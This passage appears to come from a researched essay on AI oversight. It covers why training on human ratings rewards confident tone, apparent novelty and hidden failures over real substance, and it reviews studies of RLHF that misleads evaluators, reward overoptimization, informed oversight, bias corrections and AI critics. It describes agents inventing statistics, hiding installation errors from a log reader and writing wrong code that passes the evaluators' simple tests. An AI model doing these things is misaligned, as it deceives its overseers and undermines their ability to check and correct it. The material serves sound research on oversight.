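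All these experiments on confidence used models from 2023 and 2024. The newer models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose flattering answers, which praised and agreed with the user, in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose them about half the time. That test didn't measure the effect of a confident tone, so it leaves open how strongly confidence affects judgments now. Newer models may also match their wording to their accuracy better than the 2023 models did, which would make a confident tone a better sign of accuracy than it was.

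### Novelty

An answer is novel if it contains something new to its reader or to the whole field. Novelty is normally a good sign because an answer that only repeats what the overseer knows cannot change her decision. It matters even more when she asks for research ideas, since she usually doesn't want to pay for work that others have already done. But she can recognize a novel idea only if she knows what already exists, and she cannot learn that from the proposal itself.

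In an earlier study, language technology researchers rated project ideas without knowing who wrote them, and judged those from a language model to be more novel than those from human experts. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) examined what happened when people carried out such ideas. Forty-three researchers each received one idea, assigned at random within the topics they had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the paper and the code without knowing the source of the idea.

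The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas began ahead on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas. They ended slightly behind, though with only 43 projects the final differences are too small to show that the experts' ideas were better. For individual ideas, the first reviewers' ratings were mostly only weakly related to the later ratings, and the AI ideas first rated most exciting tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

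Much of the loss came from what reviewers had taken for granted. Before the experiments, they often wrote that an idea would be strong if it worked. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before. One reviewer was impressed by an AI proposal's plan to have native speakers of several languages assess a model's output. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human assessment. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the experts' ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the main result.

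The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the researchers were not allowed to change the core of a method, and running an experiment does not make a method less new. The later reviewers may have recognized earlier work that the first ones had missed, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of the rest of the project. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar effect when they showed crowd workers an answer that belonged to a different question. The workers marked it down for factual errors as well as for relevance, although its facts had not changed. The drop of about one point may therefore overstate how much of the original novelty was only apparent.

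The first novelty ratings of the experts' ideas were right on average, at least judged by the later ratings. Reviewers may judge novelty well when the author is a person who knows the field and avoids proposing what colleagues have already published. All the ideas in the study concerned language-model prompting methods, which are cheap to test. A newer model might also propose better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024.

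In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tested the novelty of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers by asking 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the sources. The experts gave a score of 5 to a document whose method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if it took a significant part from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors about every document that scored 4 or 5. With those authors' agreement, they counted 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent) as plagiarized. The share was 36 per cent when they included cases in which they could not reach the authors.

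One of the 12 was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which the earlier study of ideas had published as an example. It describes a way to measure how unsure a language model is, and every step corresponds to a step in a paper from 2023. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" corresponds to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the model's answers are to one another. The reviewers in the earlier study rated the proposal for novelty, among other things, but did not notice the match. They had no particular reason to suspect that it was a copy.

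Gupta and Pruthi did not ask anyone to search human-written proposals in the same way, so the 24 per cent figure has no human baseline. Experts who assume plagiarism will also tend to find it, and in four cases the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. They judged 16 of the 50 documents to be mostly or completely original, so apparent novelty was sometimes real.

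A disguised copy is easier to recognize when the original is provided than when it has to be found. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognized about 89 per cent of the copies when given the originals. When they had to find the originals with an academic search engine, GPT-4o recognized 68.5 per cent and Claude 51.3 per cent. The commercial service Turnitin detected none of the 36 copies the researchers submitted.

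A renamed method may still be informative to someone. An overseer who wants to measure a model's uncertainty and has never read the 2023 paper could use the proposal and get a good result. But if she is deciding whether to fund the proposal as new research, the most valuable thing the agent could tell her is that the paper exists. She would rate the proposal as equally novel in both cases.

An overseer who rates proposals one at a time can also miss how much they resemble each other. Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of AI proposals and human papers on the same 12 topics, using a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The AI titles were about three-quarters as spread out as the human ones. Titles are a crude guide to content, but an overseer who judges each of a hundred proposals novel may have far fewer than a hundred distinct research directions.

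People rated novelty in these studies. Language models may have a different weakness as reviewers. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work which found that reviews by language models focus too much on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviews do. An agent rewarded by such a reviewer would gain less from sounding new and more from sounding rigorous.

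## How training on judgments turns the marks into the aim

A reader who gives too much credit for a confident tone will misjudge some answers. If her ratings also train the agent, its next answers will sound more confident, whether or not they are more informative.

Suppose the bridge overseer uses approval-based amplification. To decide about a bearing, she asks copies of the agent smaller questions, such as how fast a crack in it is growing. One round goes like this:

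1. The copies each answer her question about the crack. One replies that the inspection records are too sparse to tell. Another puts the growth at 0.31 millimetres a year and describes a method in a confident paragraph, although the records do not support any figure.
2. She rates each answer by how informative it seems. She has no way to measure the crack, so she gives the first answer a 4 and the second an 8.
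3. The training algorithm uses the ratings as rewards and makes answers like the second more likely.
4. In the next round, copies of the retrained agent answer her questions and help her rate the new answers.

The algorithm receives only her rating, not her reasons for it. If she gives an answer an 8 partly for a real measurement and partly for its tone, training reinforces both, and the model easily carries the tone over to questions where nobody has measured anything. The last step makes the error harder to catch, because the copies that might have flagged an unsupported figure were trained on the same ratings.

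In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong described a version of this without numerical ratings. A person sets several copies of the agent to work on a problem, each with different information or a different random seed, and stops them all when one produces a plan she likes. An agent trained on the results learns to find a plan she will accept as quickly as it can. Armstrong expected that after a few more rounds the agent would be extremely good at manipulating her. She could not then fix this, because her tools would be copies of the same agent.

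A mild preference can produce a large change in a few rounds of training. Suppose that a fifth of the first agent's answers sound assured, that the overseer accepts assured answers twice as often as hedged ones, and that each new agent imitates the accepted answers. Over four rounds, the share of assured answers rises from 20 per cent to 33, 50, 67 and 80 per cent. The share would rise more slowly if the hedged answers were better and the overseer could tell.

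Armstrong argued that screening the agents for manipulation creates the same pressure, because it selects for agents that look honest, and looking honest may be easier for a manipulative agent than for an honest one. He thought these problems were easy to patch but objected to relying on patches, because nobody would know whether any problems remained.

### How much substance the marks displace

Marks do the most damage when they compete with substance for something limited, such as the length of an answer or the computation behind it. Suppose the agent puts a share *v* of its effort into substance and the remaining share *m* into marks, and its expected rating is

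p√v + b√m

Here *p* is how much of the substance the rater can check, and *b* is how strongly marks impress her. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort, of either kind, raises the rating by less. The rating is highest when v = p²/(p² + b²). With b = 0.5, the agent maximizes its rating by spending 39 per cent of its effort on substance if p = 0.4, and 66 per cent if p = 0.7. If marks did not impress her at all, the agent would spend all its effort on substance, however little of it she could check.

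Suppose the agent began by imitating careful engineers and spent 80 per cent of its effort on substance. With p = 0.4, training on her ratings raises the score she sees by 10 per cent, from 0.58 to 0.64, but lowers the substance the agent delivers, √v, by 30 per cent, from 0.89 to 0.62. With p = 0.7, the loss of substance is only 9 per cent. A more capable agent could also make up for the loss. With p = 0.4, it spends 39 per cent of its effort on substance after training, which would match the original amount if it could put slightly more than twice as much effort into each answer.

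The result is different if marks don't compete with substance. Suppose the agent writes 16 answers and training favours the one with the highest score. The score is the sum of substance and marks, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. On average, the winning answer has 1.25 standard deviations more substance than the mean. Choosing by substance alone would have gained 1.77, so the overseer still gets 71 per cent of the possible improvement. But the winner's score is, in the same units, 2.50 above the mean, so the improvement looks twice as large as it is.

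Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if the true value and the error in the score are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in true value is a fixed fraction of the gain in score. That fraction is the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. Under these assumptions, choosing more strictly by score always improves the answers on average.

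Choosing the answer with the highest score can stop favouring substance if the rater's errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains something that raises its score far above what any honest answer could get. The top-scoring answer will be one of these 1.6 per cent of the time when there are 16 answers to choose from, and 99 per cent of the time when there are 5,000. If these errors vary enormously in size, the answer with the largest error is chosen, and its substance is only average.

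Even then, if marks and substance are independent, the best-scoring answer is no worse on average than one picked at random, because among answers with equal marks, the one with more substance always scores higher. Answers get worse than that only when marks displace substance. For example, if marks vary twice as much as substance and the two have a correlation of −0.7, the best-scoring of 16 answers has about 0.48 standard deviations less substance than a typical one. Training on ratings can otherwise make answers worse only through heavy-tailed rating errors, which on their own can only cancel an earlier improvement.

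### What the argument assumes

The argument that training on ratings will make answers less informative rests on four premises:

- The overseer can check only part of the substance.
- The agent can raise its rating more cheaply with marks than with substance.
- Training is strong enough to find and use that difference.
- Nothing later in the process corrects the result.

#### How much the rater can check

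The best-known experiment on this used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which means training on people's judgments, normally through a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks whose answers they could check but people with little time would find hard to judge. In one, the language model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, an average of 34 per program.

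The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes and access to the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. The evaluators judged the agent's work on 250 problems per task without knowing whether it came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

Wen and colleagues used two different reward models for the questions. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval rose, and the evaluators made more mistakes:

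| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the *false-positive rate*, which the researchers calculated only on problems the agent got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers had become more convincing. The evaluators had not become lazier, because they used their full three minutes on the questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained agent's programs than on the earlier ones.

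Before training, the agent sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the agent had invented. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests. Wrong programs could now pass all three to five tests, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

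In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll inspected the code and disputed the interpretation. They found that the training program had cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could only score an argument on whether it sounded convincing. The agent therefore could not learn to be right. When the critics ran the original setup themselves, the trained agent chose the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

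They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full passages to both the reward model and the agent. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the agent learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected agent's remaining wrong answers would have been.

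The original researchers replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They said that common training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long source. This is reasonable for some overseers, but the researchers thereby concede that the experiment tested a rater who could check almost nothing. In the effort model, *p* is then close to zero, and the agent should put nearly all its effort into marks. The corrected run raised *p* and also gave the agent something true to say, and the agent learned to be right. The two results support the model better than they support the claim that ordinary training makes agents misleading.

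The programming result is stronger evidence. About 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were too long for the agent's input, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward could check part of a program's correctness, using the two easiest tests, and the agent learned to pass those tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained on true correctness, the agent became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

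#### Whether marks are the cheaper way to a high rating

Training strengthens a feature only if it goes with a higher reward among the answers the agent already gives. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved this for any feature, although their subject was agreement with a user's false beliefs. When training pressure is weak, the change in how often the feature appears is roughly

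β × s(1 − s) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

where *β* is the strength of training and *s* is the share of answers that already have the feature. An agent that sounds confident in half of its answers will change about 13 times as much as one that does so in 2 per cent, if the difference in reward is the same. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change, much as heavy-tailed errors do in the selection model.

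For each of many questions, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Choosing the best-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same reward model can therefore score a mark above substance on one question and below it on another, and an average over all questions would hide the increase in agreement on some of them.

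*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured several kinds of empty or misleading language before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80 per cent of responses got the evaluator's top rating, which the paper describes as a 48 per cent increase. On a set of political questions, vague qualifiers rose by about 9.8 per cent, empty rhetoric by 6.1 per cent, unverified claims by 4.2 per cent and misleading uses of true statements by 4.1 per cent. These increases are small compared with the rise in satisfaction, which may also reflect real improvements, but they show that the higher ratings came with more language that an informative answer should avoid.

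#### How far training pushes

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as the pressure increases. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they selected answers more strictly by a small model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Researchers call this *reward overoptimization*. For choosing the best of *n* answers, the true reward followed the formula

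R = d(α − βd)

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data (this *β* is not a training strength), and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from the agent's usual ones. The divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for the best of 16. The reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

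As they noted, the fall cannot happen if errors are independent and follow a bell curve, so either the errors in real reward models have a different distribution or something else lowers the true reward. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the true reward followed a slightly different formula but still rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more data both improved the results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the possible improvement grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the divergence from the original agent that the developer allows. Allowing more divergence stops helping once *K* passes ln M. If data is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 41 per cent. In experiments with up to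 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

Both studies measured how well a reward model imitates its judge, not whether the judge was right. If the overseer overrates a confident tone, more comparisons will make the reward model copy that preference more closely. Stopping training early still helps, because an agent that has changed less from its starting point has picked up less of any habit, good or bad.

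#### Whether anything corrects the result

An overseer can discover an inflated answer when it contradicts other answers they combine it with, and a developer can discover one by testing the agent on questions with known answers. The reward model's score will not show the inflation. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted half of the preference data and found that choosing answers by the resulting reward model was no better than choosing at random, yet the scores kept rising as the selection became stricter. That result is unsurprising with labels that bad, but a developer who watched only the score would have seen steady progress.

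Asking raters to review their own judgments may not help much either. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, they missed 91 per cent of the swaps. People who miss such a swap are also unlikely to notice when a confident tone has shaped their preference.

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer contains a known mark. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would keep agreement with false beliefs from increasing, and cited earlier work in which a similar penalty had reduced it. But the penalty requires a reliable detector, and an agent trained against an imperfect one may learn to use marks that the detector misses, such as invented case histories when only decimal places are penalized.

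All four premises are most likely to hold for questions like those in the transit example, where the overseer can check little and the results take years to appear. They are least likely to hold when the rater can see the passage that contains the answer, as the corrected experiment showed.

### Hiding problems and proving too much

An agent can improve its ratings by making bad work look good or by making good work more visible. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies both strategies in cases where the overseer sees only part of what an agent has done. It compares the trained agent with an ideal one that does whatever is really best for the overseer.

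In *deceptive inflation*, the trained agent makes the overseer overestimate its work more than the ideal agent would, so the work looks better to her. The invented growth rate for the crack is an example. In *overjustification*, the agent reduces her underestimation of its work but makes the work worse for her overall. Suppose a one-line answer is worth 10 to the overseer but looks worth 8 because it doesn't show its evidence. Adding four pages of genuine readings makes it look worth 9, but lowers its actual worth to 9 because she loses time reading them. She rates the longer answer higher, although the shorter one was better for her.

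Lang and colleagues proved that if training on such ratings produces an agent that is not ideal, and the ideal agent would not get the highest ratings, the trained agent must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the overseer. On average, how good an agent's work looks to her equals how good it is, plus her overestimates, minus her underestimates. The trained agent's work looks better than the ideal agent's but is worse, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

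In both of their examples, an agent installs software while an overseer reads a log. In the first, the agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the overseer can't tell whether the agent left it alone or tried to install it and hid the failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, the missing entry looks harmless, and the agent gets a higher reward by hiding its failures than by showing them. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which she would rather not read. If she suspects that a missing message means the agent skipped the work, the agent gets a higher reward by producing the long log.

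A trusting overseer therefore encourages hidden failures, but telling her to be more suspicious may only replace them with tedious proof, which a sceptical overseer encourages. In a small simulation, Lang and colleagues tried to correct this by giving the learning algorithm an exact model of what the overseer would conclude from each log. This produced the best behaviour in three of four cases in which ordinary training had failed, but nobody has such a model of a real overseer.

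In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explained the two faults to Filan with examples from his childhood. When his parents told him to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the couch, or carry his broom through the living room on every trip so they would see him working. Filan replied that a developer who worries about what an agent is doing might welcome some overjustification. The extra evidence takes time away from the current task but could help the developer build a better agent. So whether detail is excessive depends on whether the overseer wants only this answer or also wants to know how much to trust the next one.

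### Habits and models of the overseer

An agent can do all this without knowing anything about the overseer. Emmons said the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately covers behaviour learned by trial and error and implies nothing about what happens inside the agent. The simulated installer only calculated which action earned the most reward. It had no representation of anybody's beliefs, and it still learned to hide errors.

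Such an agent has merely acquired habits that raised its ratings. A more capable agent might predict what a particular overseer can check and what will impress her, and choose its answer accordingly. If the bridge overseer bought a gauge that measures cracks, an agent with a habit of inventing growth rates would continue to do so, receive low ratings and gradually stop. An agent that predicted what she can check could stop as soon as it learned about the gauge, but still invent figures for corrosion inside the concrete, which she cannot measure. An audit of the questions she can check would expose the habit but make the more capable agent look honest.

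Habits alone could explain the experiments so far. Wen and colleagues suggested that their agent may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, because its wrong programs passed tests it had not seen in training. But the evaluators' tests were simple, and so were those it had learned to pass. The researchers also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Such probes had been almost perfect at detecting bad behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model, but this one did little better than guessing on the misleading programs. Perhaps the agent had nothing like an intention to deceive, or perhaps the probe measured the wrong signal.

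In a written exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined training an agent far more intelligent than its judges to make them report high approval. He expected it to exploit weaknesses in the judges themselves. Christiano did not expect to avoid this danger through perfect imitation, and he agreed that amplification works only if it adds ability without adding harmful optimization of this kind. He proposed an overseer that is more intelligent than the agent and has some insight into how the agent thinks. He considered this a hard problem but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic.

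## Whether a better-equipped overseer solves the problem

Developers have good reason to keep judgment scores. An overseer can score an answer minutes after reading it, even if the outcome will take ten years to appear. And the failures described so far happened because overseers missed something, which suggests giving them better tools instead of abandoning their judgment.

In the effort model from the previous section, better tools could raise p, the share of the substance the overseer can check, or lower b, how strongly marks impress her. With p = 0.4, halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise the agent's effort on substance from 39 to 72 per cent. Explanations and AI critics are meant to raise p, and corrections to reward models are meant to lower b.

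### What an abler overseer can still miss

In 2016 Christiano described the *informed oversight problem*, in which an overseer who is more capable than the agent may still miss what the agent noticed while producing a particular answer. In his example, the overseer asks for an original essay and the agent plagiarizes the argument of an obscure one. She could write a better essay herself, but she might have to search everything the agent has read to discover the copying. She can inspect the agent's searches if it looked up the source in a database, but there are none to inspect if it memorized the source in training.

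Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more formal version. Let U(y) be what an answer *y* is worth to the overseer, and B(y) the reward she gives it. Maximizing B amounts to maximizing U only if the agent, using everything it knows, cannot predict how B will differ from U. An agent that knows it copied the essay can predict that difference.

In one of Arbital's examples, an agent solves a sudoku puzzle and hands over part of the completed grid. The overseer is better at sudoku, but the puzzle has many solutions and most of hers don't match the agent's, so she cannot tell whether the partial grid can be completed. The agent can prove that it can by showing her the rest.

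Disclosure doesn't help in another example, where the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An agent can prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. Similarly, an agent writing an inspection report can show the reading that supports its estimate of a crack, but it has no short proof that it left nothing important out. The overseer therefore needs a way to make the agent volunteer evidence against its own answer.

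### Paying for explanations

Christiano considered having the agent attach an explanation to each answer and rewarding it with

B + λ·Info

Here *B* is the overseer's rating of the answer, *Info* measures how informative the explanation is, and *λ* sets how much the explanation counts. Saunders wrote in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that if a good explanation would lower the rating, the agent will either choose answers that are easy to explain but not necessarily good, or choose answers that seem good and withhold the explanation.

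Suppose Info is the number of references attached to the essay, and the agent has three options:

| Essay | B | Info | Reward if λ = 0.1 | Reward if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with two references | 7 | 2 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Copied from ten sources, none cited | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Copied from ten sources, all cited | 4 | 10 | 5 | 14 |

The agent copies and omits its sources if λ is small, and writes derivative work so that it has more to cite if λ is large. With these figures, no value in between makes the original essay its best choice, because it switches from hidden copying to cited copying at λ = 0.4, where either kind of copy would earn 8 and the original essay only 7.8. If the overseer rated the original essay 7.5, any λ between 0.25 and about 0.44 would make it the best choice. But the right range depends on how good a hidden copy looks to her, which she cannot measure unless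 she can recognize one.

Replacing the count of references with a more sophisticated measure would leave the same conflict. The agent chooses both the answer and its explanation, so it can pick an answer that gives it a lot to explain. If Info is the overseer's impression of how informative the explanation is, the agent can also raise Info by adding detail and using a confident tone.

Saunders proposed giving the overseer a memory. She rates each answer before reading its explanation, but using all earlier explanations, and Info rewards only what she could not have worked out from the earlier ones. With λ = 0.4, a copied essay that lists its sources earns 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 12 the first time, so the agent does best by copying and admitting it. If she learns from the explanation how to recognize such copies, she rates the next one 4 and the same explanation adds nothing, so the original essay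 becomes the better choice. The agent has no reason to save its admission for later, because training treats each answer as a separate episode.

The explanation has to teach her something general for this to work. A list of ten sources exposes other copies of those ten, whereas an account of how the agent disguises borrowed arguments could expose many more. Saunders acknowledged three problems:

- Training becomes harder, because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once.
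- The agent may be able to deceive the overseer before it can explain the deception well enough for her to judge it, and nobody can detect the problem in the meantime.
- The scheme does not help with deceptions that have no general explanation.

An agent could also earn a reward by admitting to a trick it never used, since an invented trick is as new to the overseer as a real one. She can check an admission of plagiarism, because comparing an essay with a named source is much easier than finding the source. She has no similar way to check an agent's account of why it trusted one inspection record over another.

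A related proposal, Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, relies on a small chance of catching the agent and a large penalty. If a randomly chosen piece of advice would expose a copied essay once in a thousand times, and copying gains the agent one point, a penalty of about 1,000 points would cancel the average gain. The proposal assumes that the developer can describe a set of possible advice that always includes some that can expose the concealment. The agent must also understand the modified reward correctly, since an agent that had never received the penalty might learn that copying increases its reward.

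The overseer could instead reject whatever she does not understand. Christiano described the drawback to 80,000 Hours with the example of an AI system that defends a particle accelerator design with a physics argument she cannot understand. She can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. Refusing can also deprive her of useful information. For example, the one-word answer about the bearing came without reasons but was valuable because the agent that gave it had a good record.

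### Correcting the reward model

When a reward model stands in for the overseer, developers can directly correct its preference for particular features. Bharadwaj and colleagues continued training their reward models on examples written to teach them not to favour such features. The models' disagreement with people's judgments fell by 22.8 per cent for vagueness and 17.1 per cent for jargon, but by only 3.4 per cent for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery, because the training overcorrected.

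In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) changed the reward model's internal activity instead. They found a direction that represents length by averaging the activity produced by long correct answers and subtracting the average for concise ones. They then removed the part of each answer's activity along this direction before the model calculated a score. They tested five reward models, four close to the best available and one older.

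The older model preferred long answers. Several of the newer ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, sometimes chose a concise wrong answer to a mathematics question over a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced both faults, and the models' average accuracy on a general test fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average. After a similar correction, they tended to prefer direct wording on questions they could answer and hedged wording on questions they got wrong, which is what an overseer would want.

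The strength of the correction mattered in a further test, where the models chose a label of low, medium or high confidence. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Confident wording carries some information, and the correction removed much of it in the second model.

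The method failed to correct reward models' tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a user's wrong suggestion. The models then preferred the user's answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. The researchers could not reduce this preference without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The reward models also scored answers partly by how closely they resembled the style of particular language models. This effect was weak on average, and the researchers did not expect a simple correction to remove it.

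Removing a mark from the reward also adds little information about which answers are right. When the corrected models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics question, average accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. A correction might matter more in training, where it also changes what the agent learns to write, though perhaps not in the way the developer intended.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted points for every token, the unit of text such models write in. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the strongest penalty.

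| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. A developer who looked only at length would have called the correction a success. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused both changes. The likely reason is that hedges take up space and reward models tend to score their absence as confidence. However, this result comes from one small model and one kind of penalty, and the fall in accuracy may have a separate cause, such as the model having less room to work towards an answer.

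Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the agent to another mark or makes its answers worse. This holds even if the testers know the true value of every test answer. Training leads the agent to write answers unlike those in the test set, and the model it started from affects which answers it ends up writing.

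An earlier correction for length cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers together. But among answers to the same question, which is where an agent's choices matter, it left all four newer reward models preferring shorter answers, and in three of them reward was more strongly linked to length than before.

The remedy is to train an agent or select its answers with the corrected reward, and then measure both correctness and several marks in the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without introducing another. Five of the corrections lowered the true quality of answers in at least one setting. One of these was the method of Fein and colleagues, although it improved answers with four of the five reward models. Even a thorough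 test covers only the marks that its designers thought to measure.

### AI critics and the perturbed-answer test

A critic is an AI system that points out possible faults in an answer. It relies on faults often being easier to confirm than to find. The bridge overseer might never notice that a growth rate isn't based on measurements, but if a critic points out that the records contain only one reading of the crack, she can check them. This raises p in her own rating.

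A critic can also be wrong, or can learn to write objections that merely sound perceptive. To test whether critics help, a developer needs realistic answers that are hard to judge but whose faults somebody knows. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on using AI to help people evaluate AI, described a way to obtain them:

1. Take a real question and an AI system's answer to it.
2. Have a person or an AI system add a subtle fault to a copy of the answer.
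3. Show each evaluator either the original or the altered answer, chosen at random, but never both.
4. Let some evaluators work alone and others with the critic.
5. Compare how often each group finds the added fault.

The original answers are included to measure false alarms. Suppose evaluators working alone reject 60 per cent of the altered answers and 20 per cent of the originals. With a critic, they reject 80 per cent of the altered answers but also 45 per cent of the originals. They catch more faults, but the gap between the two rates shrinks from 40 points to 35, so the critic has made them more suspicious but no better at telling altered answers from originals.

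Leike reported an experiment in which people looked for faults in summaries with the help of a model's critiques. Some summaries were written by an AI system, some by people, and some by people who had deliberately included a subtle fault. Evaluators found more faults in all three kinds of summary when they had the critiques, though Leike described the effect as still fairly subtle.

His audience objected to the test because altering an answer may leave traces, so evaluators learn to notice the alteration instead of the fault. An AI critic could do the same by recognizing the kind of fault an AI system would add. Faults that people add may be too easy to find. An alternative is to check the assisted evaluators against experts, but that works only for tasks where someone already trusts the experts.

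When the answer is meant to inform, some of the added faults should be omissions or vague wording rather than false statements. A tester could delete the one abnormal reading from an inspection report, or replace a specific finding with several vague ones. The test would then show whether a critic helps people notice missing substance. Without such cases, an assisted evaluator could score very well on the test and still approve a twelve-page report that is accurate but irrelevant to the repair.

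Leike hoped to build critics in levels. People train the first critic on tasks they can evaluate alone, then use it to evaluate harder tasks and train the next critic on those. He did not yet see a reliable way to tell which level a task belongs to, and therefore when to trust the critic. A capable agent might recognize and exploit a task that its evaluators cannot check. He also doubted that people have a good way of evaluating economic policy even now, so this method may not work for questions like the one about the transit system.

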